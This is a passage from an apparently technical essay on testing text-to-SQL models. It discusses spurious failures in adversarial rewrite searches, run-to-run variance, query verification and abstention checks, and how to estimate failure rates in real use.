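In a second test, GPT-5.1 judged 2,000 rewrites that the checker had accepted and agreed with the checker on 93.15% of them. Agreement was 96.52% for reworded questions, 95.62% for descriptions of irrelevant columns and 87.44% for descriptions of relevant columns. Wang and colleagues say the last figure is lower because a new description of a column that the gold query uses can easily introduce a subtle ambiguity. They treat this test as a supplement to human judgement because GPT-5.1 can also make mistakes and may miss the same ambiguities as the checker.

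### Why a search collects faulty rewrites

Neither test looked specifically at failures, and faulty rewrites are more common among failures than among rewrites in general. If a rewrite changes the right answer, a model that answers the new question correctly will disagree with the old gold result. Let $v$ be the share of accepted rewrites that are invalid and $f$ the share of valid ones on which the model fails. If every invalid rewrite produces a "failure", then

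$$\text{spurious share of failures} = \frac{v}{v + (1-v)f}$$

For example, suppose 10% of 1,000 accepted rewrites are invalid, and all 100 invalid ones count as failures. If the model also fails on 15% of the 900 valid ones, there are 135 genuine failures, and about 43% of the reported failures are spurious. If it fails on 40% of the valid ones, there are 360 genuine failures, and the spurious share is about 22%. These inputs are only illustrative, but they show that spurious failures make up a larger share of the total for a more robust model.

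The next table does the same calculation with GPT-5.1's verdicts, as if GPT-5.1 were right in every disagreement:

| Part rewritten | Accepted rewrites that GPT-5.1 considered invalid | Spurious share if the model fails on 15% of valid rewrites | Spurious share if it fails on 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 3.5% | 19% | 8% |
| Irrelevant descriptions | 4.4% | 23% | 10% |
| Relevant descriptions | 12.6% | 49% | 26% |
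| All | 6.9% | 33% | 16% |

SAGE's first round gives a rough upper limit on the share of failures caused by invalid rewrites. It made 2,469 attempts on Gemma-3's 823 BIRD cases and found at least one failure in 445 of them. If 6.85% of the rewrites were invalid, they caused at most 169 spurious failures, or 38% of 445. The true share is probably lower, because some cases failed more than once and a model may still read an ambiguous question in the original way.

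In later rounds, a smaller share of the failures could be genuine, because SAGE presents the catalogue entries to the rewriter as "successful attack strategies". If the checker misses a certain kind of ambiguity, the catalogue will describe it as a weakness of the model, and the rewriter may produce more of that ambiguity.

Human review in a related field suggests that this is a real concern. In language-task experiments by Cho and colleagues, roughly 60% of the reviewed violations were real faults, and the most common cause of false alarms was a faulty change to the input. For example, a transformation meant to add a spelling mistake turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into "What is the apitpul of Chile?" SAGE has a checker to remove such cases and these experiments did not, so their share of false alarms doesn't apply to SAGE.

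### The same request, a different answer

A model that chooses its output partly at random can fail on a rewrite by chance. Wang and colleagues used each target model's default sampling settings, so this could happen in their experiments. If a model had a 5% chance of error each time it received the *unchanged* request, 21 attempts would expose a failure in

$$1 - 0.95^{21} \approx 66\%$$

of the cases. The table compares this with SAGE's results for Gemma-3 on BIRD. It also shows how many cases a search would expose if 6.85% of its rewrites were invalid and the model never made a mistake:

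| Maximum attempts per case | Chance errors only (5%) | Invalid rewrites only (6.85%) | Both | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 19% | 31% | 54% |
| 12 | 46% | 57% | 77% | 73% |
| 21 | 66% | 77% | 92% | 84% |

For 12 and 21 attempts, the two kinds of false failure together would expose more cases than SAGE did, even though SAGE's figures also include genuine failures. The calculation must therefore overestimate the effect of false failures. One likely reason is that it gives every case the same risk. An average error rate of 5% could also mean that one case in ten has a 50% chance of error and the others have none. Then 21 attempts would expose only 10% of the cases.

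A given average risk of false failure affects the most cases when it is spread evenly across them. If the two rates are right for Gemma-3, false failures therefore explain at most 31 of the 54 percentage points in the first round, and at least 23 are genuine. Most of the additional cases in rounds two and three, and so most of SAGE's lead over the fixed catalogue here, could still be false failures.

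### How much models vary

The 5% is an assumption, but measurements on text-to-SQL are similar. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Anavi, Aisenberg and colleagues (2026) sent each question to GPT-4.1 100 times and marked each result right or wrong. For 83 finance questions from BIRD, an average of 95.3% of the results for a question had the more common verdict, and 4.7% had the opposite one. On two sets of questions from real customers, the average share with the more common verdict was 84.1% (25 questions) and 93.5% (19 questions). These sets are small, but they suggest that results can vary more on a company's own data.

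Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next piece of text, reduces the variation but doesn't remove it, because a server processes several requests at once and its rounding varies slightly with which requests it handles together. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?*, effectively ran the same BIRD questions twice with greedy decoding. Llama-3.3-70B, which he used through a commercial service, lost at least 29 of its 839 correct answers on the second run, or 3.5%. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, which he ran on rented hardware, lost at least 7 of 842, or 0.8%. Both figures are minimums because he could compare only the questions where the model's second query ran without error.

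Results vary more between runs on longer programming tasks, since an agent can go wrong at many points. *WatchPoint* (2026) included two pairs of runs in which the model's first attempts should have been identical. Even with greedy decoding, 11.5% of the web-development tasks changed between pass and fail in one pair, and 12.7% in the other. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted 107 planning and optimisation tasks three times each. It solved 47 at least once but only 14 all three times.

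This also weakens the argument that failing on a case the model originally solved is evidence of fragility. If the model solved the case by luck, it will probably fail the next time regardless of the rewrite.

The risk is uneven in at least one experiment. *AgentLens* (2026) ran the model GLM-5.1 five times on 32 test items. The model passed 15 items every time and failed one every time, so all the variation came from the other 16. The amount of variation also differs between models. In *EvoWeb* (2026), which tests agents on changing web applications, the overall score of Claude Fable 5 had a standard deviation of 0.004 over three runs, while those of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 varied by about 0.025. Three runs are too few to measure this variation precisely.

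### Resending the original request

A simple control would separate the effect of rewording from chance. For each case, the tester sends the original request as many times as the search sent rewrites, with the same settings, and counts the case as a failure if any result is wrong. If the search finds failures in 84% of cases and the control finds them in 30%, rewording accounts for at most the other 54 percentage points, because some of those failures may come from invalid rewrites.

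Wang and colleagues don't report such a control. Other robustness studies mostly use greedy decoding instead. *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation* (2025), for example, follows ReCode in using it to remove randomness and gives each model five changed prompts per task. Beskorovainyi's results suggest that a few percent of the answers could still change by chance.

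Cho and colleagues included a relation that left the input unchanged. The two outputs from the same input still disagreed in 10% of tests, compared with 17% when a model had paraphrased the input. More than half of the disagreements after a paraphrase might therefore have occurred without the paraphrase. The comparison is rough because the two relations may have a different mix of tasks, and the software that compared free-text answers sometimes treated equivalent answers as different.

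Combining rewording with repetition is practical. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) tested several paraphrases of each instruction, ran each prompt three times and added control prompts of the same length. It mainly measured how much the agents reasoned and what this cost, but the same design would work for measuring errors.

### Requests that nobody would write

A rewrite can leave the correct answer unchanged and still be a poor test if its wording is unrealistic. *MoT* (2025) found that shuffling the words in a task description reduced performance on HumanEval more than any other change tested. Even the most robust prompting method lost about 40% of its pass@1. Few programmers would submit a shuffled description, so this result is weak evidence of the failures they would encounter.

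Researchers usually ask people to judge naturalness. ReCode's annotators rated it separately from meaning, whereas SAGE's annotators gave one verdict for both. SAGE's annotators should have marked a rewrite invalid if it preserved the meaning but sounded absurd, but the SAGE paper gives no separate figure for naturalness.

The standard also depends on who writes the text. Users write the questions, but a developer usually writes the column descriptions once, and every later question depends on them. SAGE's instructions for relevant columns allow "multilingual expressions", so the rewriter could describe `customer_id` partly in French. That would be strange in the shop's database but normal in a Canadian government department's. A tester could mix real and rewritten descriptions from the same company and consider the rewrites realistic enough if reviewers can't tell them apart.

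An unnatural request can still reveal a real weakness. If a model counts orders instead of customers when a question contains three subordinate clauses, a simpler wording might cause the same mistake, but the tester has to find one that does before claiming that users will encounter the problem.

### Arguments that the failures are real

Wang and colleagues conclude from the agreement figures that invalid rewrites don't dominate SAGE's results. The upper limit of 38% for the first round on Gemma-3 supports this conclusion if GPT-5.1's verdicts are about right. But the figures can't establish that nearly all failures are genuine, and they provide no information about chance errors.

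Another argument that the failures are genuine is that they transfer, since a catalogue built from one model helps to expose failures in others. This is some evidence against chance, because one model's random errors shouldn't reveal much about another model. But it doesn't rule out invalid rewrites, because a strategy that changes a question's meaning in ways the checker misses would produce apparent failures in every model, especially those that read the new question correctly.

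Training on the failures also improved another model, which is some evidence that most of the rewrites make sense. However, each training example includes a correct query for a BIRD question. Part of the gain could come from the extra training on these queries, so a training set with many invalid rewrites could also help.

Cho and colleagues argue that random variation isn't a major concern because most failures recur. They ran 99,099 failing tests ten times each, counting the original run. The failure occurred in at least six runs for 62% of the tests and in all ten for 28%. But failures that recur aren't necessarily genuine. False alarms caused by a faulty input recurred in all ten runs 46% of the time, compared with 21% for genuine faults. Rerunning tests removes chance errors but keeps many of these false alarms, so the remaining failures still need human review.

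### Confirming a failure

A tester can first run the original and rewritten requests ten more times each. The run that first exposed the failure shouldn't count, because the search selected it for being wrong. If the model gets the original wrong once and the rewrite wrong eight times, the difference is very unlikely to be chance ($p \approx 0.005$ in Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions). Ten runs can't confirm a small effect. Distinguishing a 5% error rate from a 15% one takes about 140 runs of each version. Anavi and colleagues found almost no correlation between successive runs, so standard formulas for independent trials work well enough.

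SAGE exposed 695 cases for Gemma-3 on BIRD. Checking one failure per case in this way would take 13,900 queries, fewer than the 17,283 attempts the search allows. A tester who runs many such comparisons should also use a stricter significance threshold than usual, because some will look significant by chance.

The next step is to find the smallest change that still causes the failure. Suppose SAGE rewrote the descriptions of three columns in `orders`, and the model now leaves out `DISTINCT`. The tester restores the original descriptions one at a time and reruns the model each time. If the failure still occurs when only the description of `customer_id` is changed, the tester shortens that change too, perhaps until the only addition to the original text is the word "unique". This gives much better evidence of the cause than the summariser's guess. It also makes an unrealistic rewrite more natural,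 and a reviewer can judge a one-word change more easily than three new descriptions.

Finally, people should review a random sample of the failures that recur. They should decide the right result for each rewritten request without seeing the model's answer, so that it doesn't influence them. If they consider more than one result reasonable, the failure doesn't count as genuine. They should judge separately whether the rewrite keeps the original meaning and whether it sounds natural. Including some rewrites that the model handled correctly would keep reviewers from assuming that every case contains an error. If they judge 70 of 100 failures genuine, the true share is probably between 60% and 78%.

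The reviewers also need to look at the query itself, because a fault in the surrounding software can recur as reliably as a fault in the model. Beskorovainyi used one service that removed spaces next to digits, so `> 500 AND` arrived as `>500AND` and the query didn't run. Two complete runs through this service scored within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but both scores were about three points too low.

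## Do the failures found help to repair or guard a system?

A developer can train a model on the failures a search finds, turn them into correction rules, or use them to decide when the system should withhold an answer. Wang and colleagues used SAGE's failures only for training. The model improved, but they didn't check whether ordinary training examples would have helped as much. The published correction rules come from failures on ordinary questions, and the checks for deciding when to withhold an answer don't use collected failures.

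### Training on the failures

Wang and colleagues ran SAGE on 1,000 questions from BIRD's training set, with Gemma-3 as the target, and obtained 1,580 failing examples. They then continued the training of a different model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on these examples. They used LoRA, a method that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small number of added ones. Before and after the training, they tested the model on BIRD's development set:

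| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the standard questions | 42.63% | 52.87% |
| Accuracy under SAGE's attack | 4.37% | 9.58% |
| Attempts per discovery | 3.61 | 4.59 |

More than 90% of the questions still fail under attack, but this includes those the model got wrong before the attack. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of the 1,534 development questions. If both accuracies cover the whole set, the model solved 654 questions before training and still answered 67 correctly under attack. After training, it solved 811 and still answered 147 correctly under attack. By these counts, SAGE broke 90% of the solved questions before training and 82% afterwards.

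If that share had stayed at 90%, about 83 questions would have survived, because the model solved more of them to begin with. Greater robustness accounts for the other 64.

But the improvement may not be due to the search, since each example also contains a correct query for a BIRD question. Accuracy on the standard questions rose by 10 points, twice as much as accuracy under attack, so the model probably learned a good deal about BIRD in general. It may even have learned the annotators' mistakes, such as leaving out `DISTINCT`, which would raise its score because BIRD's gold queries contain the same mistakes.

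Wang and colleagues do not report two controls that would help show whether the failures themselves were useful. The first would train the same model on 1,580 ordinary BIRD examples with the same settings. If that model did as well, the adversarial content would have added nothing. The second could use rewrites that Gemma-3 answered correctly, to separate the value of the failures from the value of more varied wording.

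They interpret the rise in attempts needed to find each failure as a sign that the model has become more resilient. However, they tested the model with the same kind of search that produced the training examples, so it may have adapted to SAGE's style of rewriting. Tests on Spider-Syn or Dr.Spider would show whether the improvement extends to changes that SAGE didn't write.

### Turning failures into correction rules

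Rules don't require access to the model's parameters. *DexterSQL* makes them from failures on about 3,000 ordinary training questions. It discards failures that concern only one database, such as a mix-up between two particular columns, then groups similar failures and drops the small groups. A language model then writes a rule for each remaining group.

The system then tries each rule on a mixture of correct and incorrect queries. It accepts the rule if it repairs at least one query and

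$$\frac{\text{correct queries broken}}{\text{incorrect queries repaired}} < 0.2$$

For example, a rule might add `DISTINCT` when a query counts people in a table of events. This would repair a query meant to count customers but break one meant to count orders. If the rule repaired 20 queries and broke 3, the ratio of broken to repaired queries would be 0.15 and the system would accept the rule. If it broke 5, the model would have to revise it, for up to three rounds.

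When a user asks a question, the system writes candidate queries and repairs any that don't run. A language model then picks the rules that seem relevant and applies them.

With GPT-OSS-120B, the full system scored 70.4% on BIRD's development set and the same system without the rules scored 67.5%, a difference of about 44 questions. Because the two systems differ only in the rules, this comparison measures the rules' contribution more directly than the SAGE experiment measures the contribution of adversarial training.

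The system counts any disagreement with the gold query as a failure, but over a quarter of BIRD's items are faulty, so some rules may teach the model to imitate the annotators' errors. A test on corrected items would show how much of the 2.9-point gain remains. It is unknown whether failures from an adversarial search would produce better rules. A developer could turn SAGE's failures into rules in the same way, since they come with gold queries.

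### Rewriting the request

The evolutionary search in *From Failing to Passing* produces rules that change the task description instead of the code. Akli and colleagues applied the final rules to tasks from LiveCodeBench and APPS, another collection of programming problems, that a model had failed at first. They compared this with self-repair, in which the model sees its own code and an error message and tries again:

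| Model | Benchmark | Failed at first | Solved with the rules | Solved by self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | LiveCodeBench | 194 | 23 (11.9%) | 9 (4.6%) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | APPS | 268 | 22 (8.2%) | 6 (2.2%) |
| Codestral-22B | LiveCodeBench | 190 | 41 (21.6%) | 15 (7.9%) |
| Codestral-22B | APPS | 253 | 35 (13.8%) | 15 (5.9%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | LiveCodeBench | 72 | 26 (36.1%) | 20 (27.8%) |
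| Claude Haiku 4.5 | APPS | 108 | 30 (27.8%) | 22 (20.4%) |

The rules that evolved in the search on Codestral also help Claude Haiku 4.5, but the lead over self-repair is only six and eight tasks.

In one task, Codestral had to add up the values of all substrings of a string of digits. The description defined the sum only in mathematical notation, and the model failed both tests. Three rules restated the aim in words, simplified the notation and made the function name neutral. Codestral's new program passed, although three rounds of repair from error messages had not helped.

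Any rewording might have turned some failures into passes. The models used greedy decoding, so a second attempt with the same wording would rarely give a different program, but a harmless paraphrase could. Akli and colleagues didn't include such paraphrases as a control.

The search's contribution is also unclear, because the search started from six handwritten rules. When it started without any, it produced rules that improved results on the training tasks but not on the test tasks. The paper doesn't report how well the six original rules do on their own.

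Even with both rewriting and repair from error messages, 67 to 83% of the first two models' failures remained unsolved. The method also needs a failing test to start. A programmer may have one, but the shop manager has no test to show that a number is wrong.

### Checks on whether a query runs

A guard for the manager's system has to work without a gold query. The simplest kind checks whether the query is valid and will run, as SafeQL does. This catches misspelt column names but not a valid query that answers the wrong question, because the check doesn't use the question.

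The query with `COUNT(*)` correctly answers "How many orders did we have in 2025?" but not "How many customers ordered in 2025?" A check that receives only the query and the database gives the same result for both questions, so it must be wrong for one of them.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-SQLFix*, take such checks further. Their program breaks a query into parts, such as its tables, joins and filters, and compares these with the schema and general rules of SQL. It then gives a language model a list of the rules the query violates. The program accepts the model's repair only if the repair reduces the number of violations, doesn't bring back an old one and leaves the rest of the query intact.

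In one of their examples, the question is which district the account linked to order 33333 belongs to. The first query doesn't run, because it uses the reserved word `order` as a table name without quotation marks and takes a column from a table that it never includes. Post-SQLFix adds the quotation marks without using the language model. The language model then adds the missing table but drops the filter for order 33333, so the new query runs but returns the district of every account. A check that only tests whether the query runs would accept it, but Post-SQLFix detects that the filter is missing and rejects the repair.

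Guo and colleagues report that the program fixes 77.8% of the execution errors that remain after a repair step based on the database's error messages. Accuracy rose by up to 11.6 percentage points in tests with six model configurations and three versions of SQL. But the program can protect a filter only if the original query included it. The manager's row-counting query violates none of the rules, so it would pass.

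### Checks that compare the query with the question

In *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues at Google (2026) compared three versions of a check that does consider the question. Each version is a function $V(q, s, d)$ that uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to accept or reject a query $s$, given the question $q$ and the schema $d$.

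The *direct critique*, an existing method, prompts the model to judge whether the query answers the question. The *round-trip critique* has the model translate the query back into a question without seeing the original question. A second call rates how closely the two questions match on a scale from 1 to 5, and the check rejects the query if the score is below 4. For the manager's query, the translation might be "How many orders were there in 2025?", which would expose the error.

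In the *synthetic execution* check, the model makes up a plausible answer to the question and then invents a small database for which that answer is right. The check runs the query on this database and compares the result with the answer. For the manager's question, the model might choose the answer 2 and invent three orders from 2025 by two customers. The row-counting query would return 3, so the check would reject it. The check would miss the error if every customer in the invented table had ordered only once. In a variant, the model invents the data first and then works out the answer. This variant caught slightly fewer wrong queries.

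They tested the checks on queries that a strong generator had written for Spider, BIRD and KaggleDBQA, a smaller benchmark, along with the gold queries:

| Check | Wrong queries rejected | Correct queries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Direct critique | 22.5% | 6.2% |
| Round-trip critique | 34.2% | 15.8% |
| Synthetic execution | 40.5% | 16.9% |
| Round trip and synthetic execution | 59.8% | 30.5% |
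| All three | 63.6% | 32.6% |

In the last two rows, a query passes only if every check accepts it. Round trip and synthetic execution combine well because they mostly make different mistakes. Both accepted 40% of the wrong queries, close to the 39% expected if their errors were independent. But running both takes four model calls and over 90 seconds, which is a long time when the user only needs a simple number.

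In a small sample of wrong queries that passed, the main faults were missing output columns and overly broad filters, such as those that used `OR` instead of `AND`.

### When to withhold an answer

A system can use these checks to *abstain*, which means that it tells the user it has no reliable answer. The generator that Alrashed and colleagues used was right on 73.0% of the questions. With all three checks, it answered 59.2% of the questions and was right on 83.1% of those. Per 1,000 questions, this works out as follows:

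| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 730 | 270 | 0 |
| All three checks | 492 | 100 | 408 |

The checks prevent 170 wrong answers and withhold 238 right ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Alrashed and colleagues use a score from earlier work that gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and $-X$ for a wrong answer:

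$$U_X = \frac{n_{\text{correct}} - X \cdot n_{\text{incorrect}}}{Q}$$

Here $Q$ is the number of questions. The checks improve the score if $170X > 238$, which means the penalty for a wrong answer must be more than 1.4 times the credit for a right one. If the penalty is more than about 4.9 times the credit, the score is negative even with the checks, and the company would do better not to use the system. Alrashed and colleagues suggest a factor of 10 for high-stakes uses.

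These figures depend on the benchmarks' gold queries, many of which are wrong. One in KaggleDBQA looks for fires in New York when the question is about North Carolina. Another, in BIRD, counts the cities in Orange County, Virginia, without `DISTINCT`. The result is correct for Orange County, but the same query for Loudoun County would return 36 instead of 16.

Alrashed and colleagues inspected 90 gold queries that synthetic execution had rejected. In 63 of them (70%), the query was wrong or the question was ambiguous. They attribute over two-thirds of "generator failures" to flawed labels on this basis, but they sampled rejected gold queries, not the generator's failures. The 70% figure also gives small groups of queries the same weight as large ones. Their estimate weighted by group size is 63% (674 of 1,067 rejected gold queries).

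The pattern of rejections helps identify faulty gold queries. When the check rejected the gold query but accepted the generator's, 43 of the 45 sampled items were faulty, compared with 20 of 45 when it rejected both.

After correcting for these faults, the researchers estimate that synthetic execution rejects about 4% of correct queries (99% confidence interval 2% to 9%) and catches about 59% of wrong ones. They give no corrected rates for the three checks together, which probably also perform better than the benchmark figures suggest.

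### Rewording as a guard

MRSQLGen uses a metamorphic relation as a guard by rewording the request and comparing the results. Chance errors mislead a tester measuring the effect of wording, but a guard should still catch them, because the user should know if the generator counts orders on one attempt and customers on the next. The guard misses any mistake that the generator makes for every wording.

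Agreement between queries can be misleading even when they come from different methods. *DexterSQL* writes twelve candidate queries per question using three methods and returns the most common result if more than 60% of them agree. Otherwise, a language model chooses between the leading candidates. At least one candidate was right for 77.9% of BIRD's questions, but the final choice was right for only 70.4%.

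The choice of rewordings also affects how well a guard works. For 84% of the BIRD questions that Gemma-3 had answered correctly, SAGE found at least one rewrite that changed the result. A guard that tried the same rewrites and abstained after any disagreement would withhold all of those correct answers. Using ordinary paraphrases and a majority vote would cause fewer false alarms but miss some errors.

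SAGE's failure catalogue might be more useful for choosing test data. Alrashed and colleagues acknowledge that their invented databases don't reliably include cases such as missing or boundary values, and they leave adversarial methods for creating such cases to future work. For example, if the catalogue recorded that a generator counts people twice when their IDs repeat, the synthetic execution check could include a repeated ID whenever a question asks how many people there are. A developer could then measure whether this catches more wrong queries without rejecting more correct ones.

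## What can search results say about how often a system will fail in use?

A question counts toward SAGE's 77% exposure rate on BIRD if the generator fails on even one of up to 21 rewrites, so the rate is not an estimate of how many users' requests will fail. Suppose that 100 questions have 21 possible wordings each, and that the generator fails on exactly one wording of each of 77 questions and on no others. The exposure rate is 77%. But if users choose all wordings equally often, only 77 of every 2,100 requests fail, or 3.7%, and if nobody uses those 77 wordings, none do.

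The failure rate can also be higher than the exposure rate, because SAGE leaves out every question that the model gets wrong at the start, and users ask questions like those too. For Gemma-3, SAGE left out 711 of BIRD's 1,534 questions.

### Reliability depends on what users ask

To get from a list of failures to a failure rate, a tester has to know how often each request occurs. The *operational profile* is a probability distribution over all possible requests. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998), in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, write $Q(t)$ for the probability that the next input is $t$. The failure probability $\theta$ is the total probability of the inputs on which the program fails, and the reliability $R(N)$ is the probability that it handles $N$ inputs in a row without a failure:

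$$\theta = \sum_{t \,\in\, \text{failure set}} Q(t) \qquad\qquad R(N) = (1-\theta)^N$$

This assumes that a program always gives the same result for the same input. A language model may not, so each request needs its own failure probability $p(t)$:

$$\theta = \sum_t Q(t)\,p(t)$$

With $\theta$ at 1%, the chance of 100 right answers in a row is only 37%.

The same generator can be reliable for one person and unreliable for another. In this invented example, the shop's manager and its marketing assistant use the same system:

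| Request | Failure probability | Share of manager's requests | Share of assistant's requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total sales in a period | 1% | 80% | 30% |
| Number of customers in a period | 20% | 5% | 50% |
| Value of shipped orders | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| **All requests** | | **3.3% fail** | **12.3% fail** |

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the reliability of operating systems differs greatly from one site to another. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

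### Finding faults or measuring reliability

Software testers have long disagreed about whether to look for failures or to imitate normal use. Frankl and colleagues call the first approach *debug testing*, in which the tester picks the inputs most likely to cause failures, as SAGE does. They call the second *operational testing*, in which the tester draws inputs at random from the operational profile and waits for failures to appear.

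Supporters of Cleanroom, a development method that relies on formal methods and operational testing, generally skipped debug testing, arguing that operational testing finds failures in proportion to how much they matter. The critic Beizer replied that Cleanroom leads to "false confidence", and experienced developers of software such as flight controls were alarmed by the idea of giving up debug testing.

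Earlier comparisons had asked which approach was more likely to find at least one failure. Frankl and colleagues instead asked how reliable the program would be after developers had fixed everything that the tests exposed. Suppose that a program has $m$ kinds of failure. Kind $i$ occurs with probability $q_i$ per request in use and $d_i$ per debug test. After $T$ tests and the resulting fixes, the expected failure probability is

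$$\text{debug: } \sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i(1-d_i)^T \qquad\qquad \text{operational: } \sum_{i=1}^{m} q_i(1-q_i)^T$$

Each term multiplies the frequency of a failure in use by the chance that all $T$ tests miss it. Debug testing does better if $d_i$ is greater than $q_i$ for every kind of failure. If it mostly finds failures that hardly ever occur in use, developers keep fixing failures but the program barely becomes more reliable. Frankl and colleagues call this the "debugger's nightmare".

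### Fifty rare failures and one common one

Suppose the shop's generator has 51 kinds of failure. The most common one, counting orders when someone asks in plain words how many customers ordered, affects 1 in 200 requests. Each of the other 50 needs its own odd wording, which turns up once in 100,000 requests. All 51 together cause a failure rate of 0.55%. Fixing the 50 rare ones would lower it to 0.50%, while fixing only the common one would lower it to 0.05%.

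A search like SAGE could easily find the 50 and miss the one, because it discards questions that the model already gets wrong in their original wording. Assume that each attempt has a 1% chance of hitting each rare failure and no chance of hitting the common one. The formulas then give the following results for 500 tests:

| Method | Kinds of failure found, on average | Failure rate after fixes |
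|---|---|---|
| Search | 49.7 | 0.50% |
| Random sample of real requests | 1.2 | 0.09% |

The search looks about forty times as productive and leaves the system more than five times as likely to fail.

Without the common failure, the search would do better than operational testing. A sample of 500 real requests would have only a 22% chance of containing any of the 50 rare failures, while the search would still remove nearly all of them. Operational testing becomes less useful for finding failures as a system improves.

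Frankl and colleagues give an example in which even a good search misses its target. A program has one large failure, which occurs in 1% of uses, and five small ones at 0.1% each. To get the total down from 1.5% to 1%, the testers must find either the large failure or all five small ones. They have six tests. The debug testers use one test per failure and have a 1% chance of finding the large one:

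| Method | Chance of finding any failure | Chance of reaching the target |
|---|---|---|
| Operational testing | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Debug testing, certain to find each small failure | 100% | 100% |
| Debug testing, 70% chance for each small failure | 99.8% | 17.6% |
| Debug testing, 50% chance for each small failure | 96.9% | 4.1% |

In the last row, the debug testers almost always find something but reach the target less often than the operational testers. Frankl and colleagues admit that the example is contrived. They also assume that each fix removes one kind of failure and does no harm. This assumption is doubtful for a language model, since retraining can change its answer to any request. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do, and that only a long run without failures can restore confidence.

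### How much can testing prove?

Littlewood and Strigini wrote about systems such as aircraft controls, which are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They show that testing gives diminishing returns. For one command and control system, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Common faults tend to appear first, so the remaining ones are rarer and fixing them helps less. In data on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

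Even a perfect test result supports only a modest claim. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for an observer with no prior beliefs about the program, a run of $t_0$ hours without failure gives a probability of

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

that it will run for another $t$ hours without one. After 1,000 hours, the odds of another 1,000 are even. To expect a billion hours with even odds, the observer would have to watch the program for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

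A query generator for a shop has to meet a much lower standard, and here a sample of requests can be enough. If the failure probability is $\theta$, then $n$ requests all succeed with probability $(1-\theta)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a perfect sample at 95% confidence:

$$(1-\theta)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

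A run of 300 representative requests without a failure supports a failure rate below about 1%. If the true rate were 1% or more, a sample of 300 would have no failures at most about 5% of the time. One failure among the 300 raises the upper limit on the rate to about 1.6%. Supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 representative requests without a failure.

Today's generators will rarely get every answer right on a sample of difficult data, but the sample still gives an estimate of the failure rate. If 60 of 300 answers are wrong, the rate is probably between 16% and 25%.

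These calculations depend on several assumptions:

- The requests are a random, independent sample of what users ask. If one employee sends the same question every morning, 300 of those requests are closer to one test than to 300. A random draw from the whole log avoids this, though last month's log may not resemble next month's requests.
- The system stays the same. A new model, prompt or schema description changes the failure probabilities, and a commercial provider may update a model without the user noticing. Tests of the old version then no longer support the bound.
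- The oracle is reliable. If it catches only half of all wrong answers, 300 apparent successes support a rate below 2% instead of 1%.

The last condition makes large samples slow to check. Real requests come without gold queries, so someone has to work out the right answers. At ten minutes per request, 300 requests take 50 hours and 3,000 take 500. Yet even at a 0.1% failure rate, Uber's generator, with its 1.2 million queries a month, would return about 1,200 wrong answers each month.

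### What a search that finds nothing shows

A search that finds no failures is evidence only about the requests it could have produced. For example, if SAGE's rewriter never abbreviates dates, its results don't show how the generator handles "in '25".

Researchers who study fuzzers have tried to measure what such a search leaves undiscovered. The *residual risk* is the probability that the next test input triggers an error when none has done so yet. Marcel Böhme's *STADS* (2018) estimates it with a method from ecology. Ecologists can't catch every insect in a rainforest, but if many of the species in their sample appear only once, they have probably missed many others. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) applies the same reasoning to tests. The "species" are usually parts of the program's code, and a test discovers one by running it. If $f_1$ parts have each appeared in exactly one of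 $n$ tests, the Good–Turing estimator is

$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n}$$

With 12 such parts after 1,000 tests, the estimate is 1.2%. An undiscovered error would also count as a new species, so the chance of discovering such an error is at most the chance of discovering any new species.

The Good–Turing estimate can be much too high, because one test may reach many new parts of the code at once. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes a program with a large section that tests rarely enter. When the 100th test enters it, the number of parts seen only once rises from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate becomes 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that reach such parts. Three of the 100 tests do, so their estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, their median error was a fifth of the Good–Turing estimator's.

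The usual estimates can be much too low in an adaptive search, because they assume that the chance of finding a particular error stays constant, when it rises as the search learns where to look. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* that a tester who ignores this may have to run the search orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated level of risk. SAGE's catalogue also changes from round to round, so the same problem would arise there.

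A language model doesn't have separate branches of code for different requests, so to use these methods on a query generator, a tester would need a substitute, such as the structures of the generated queries. But a query that counts the wrong thing can have an ordinary structure, such as `SELECT COUNT(*)`, so a search might stop producing new structures long before it reveals that failure. Even a good estimate would apply only to the inputs that the search generates. It could help a tester decide when to stop searching, but it wouldn't give the failure rate for users.

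### Forecasting rare failures

Some failures are too rare to appear in a sample of practical size but will probably occur among millions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts them from requests that haven't failed yet. It measures each request's *elicitation probability* $p$, the probability that the model's output shows the unwanted behaviour. A request that produces a good answer on one attempt may still have a $p$ of 1%, which can be estimated by repeating the request many times or sometimes calculated from the model's output probabilities.

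The researchers convert each $p$ into a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

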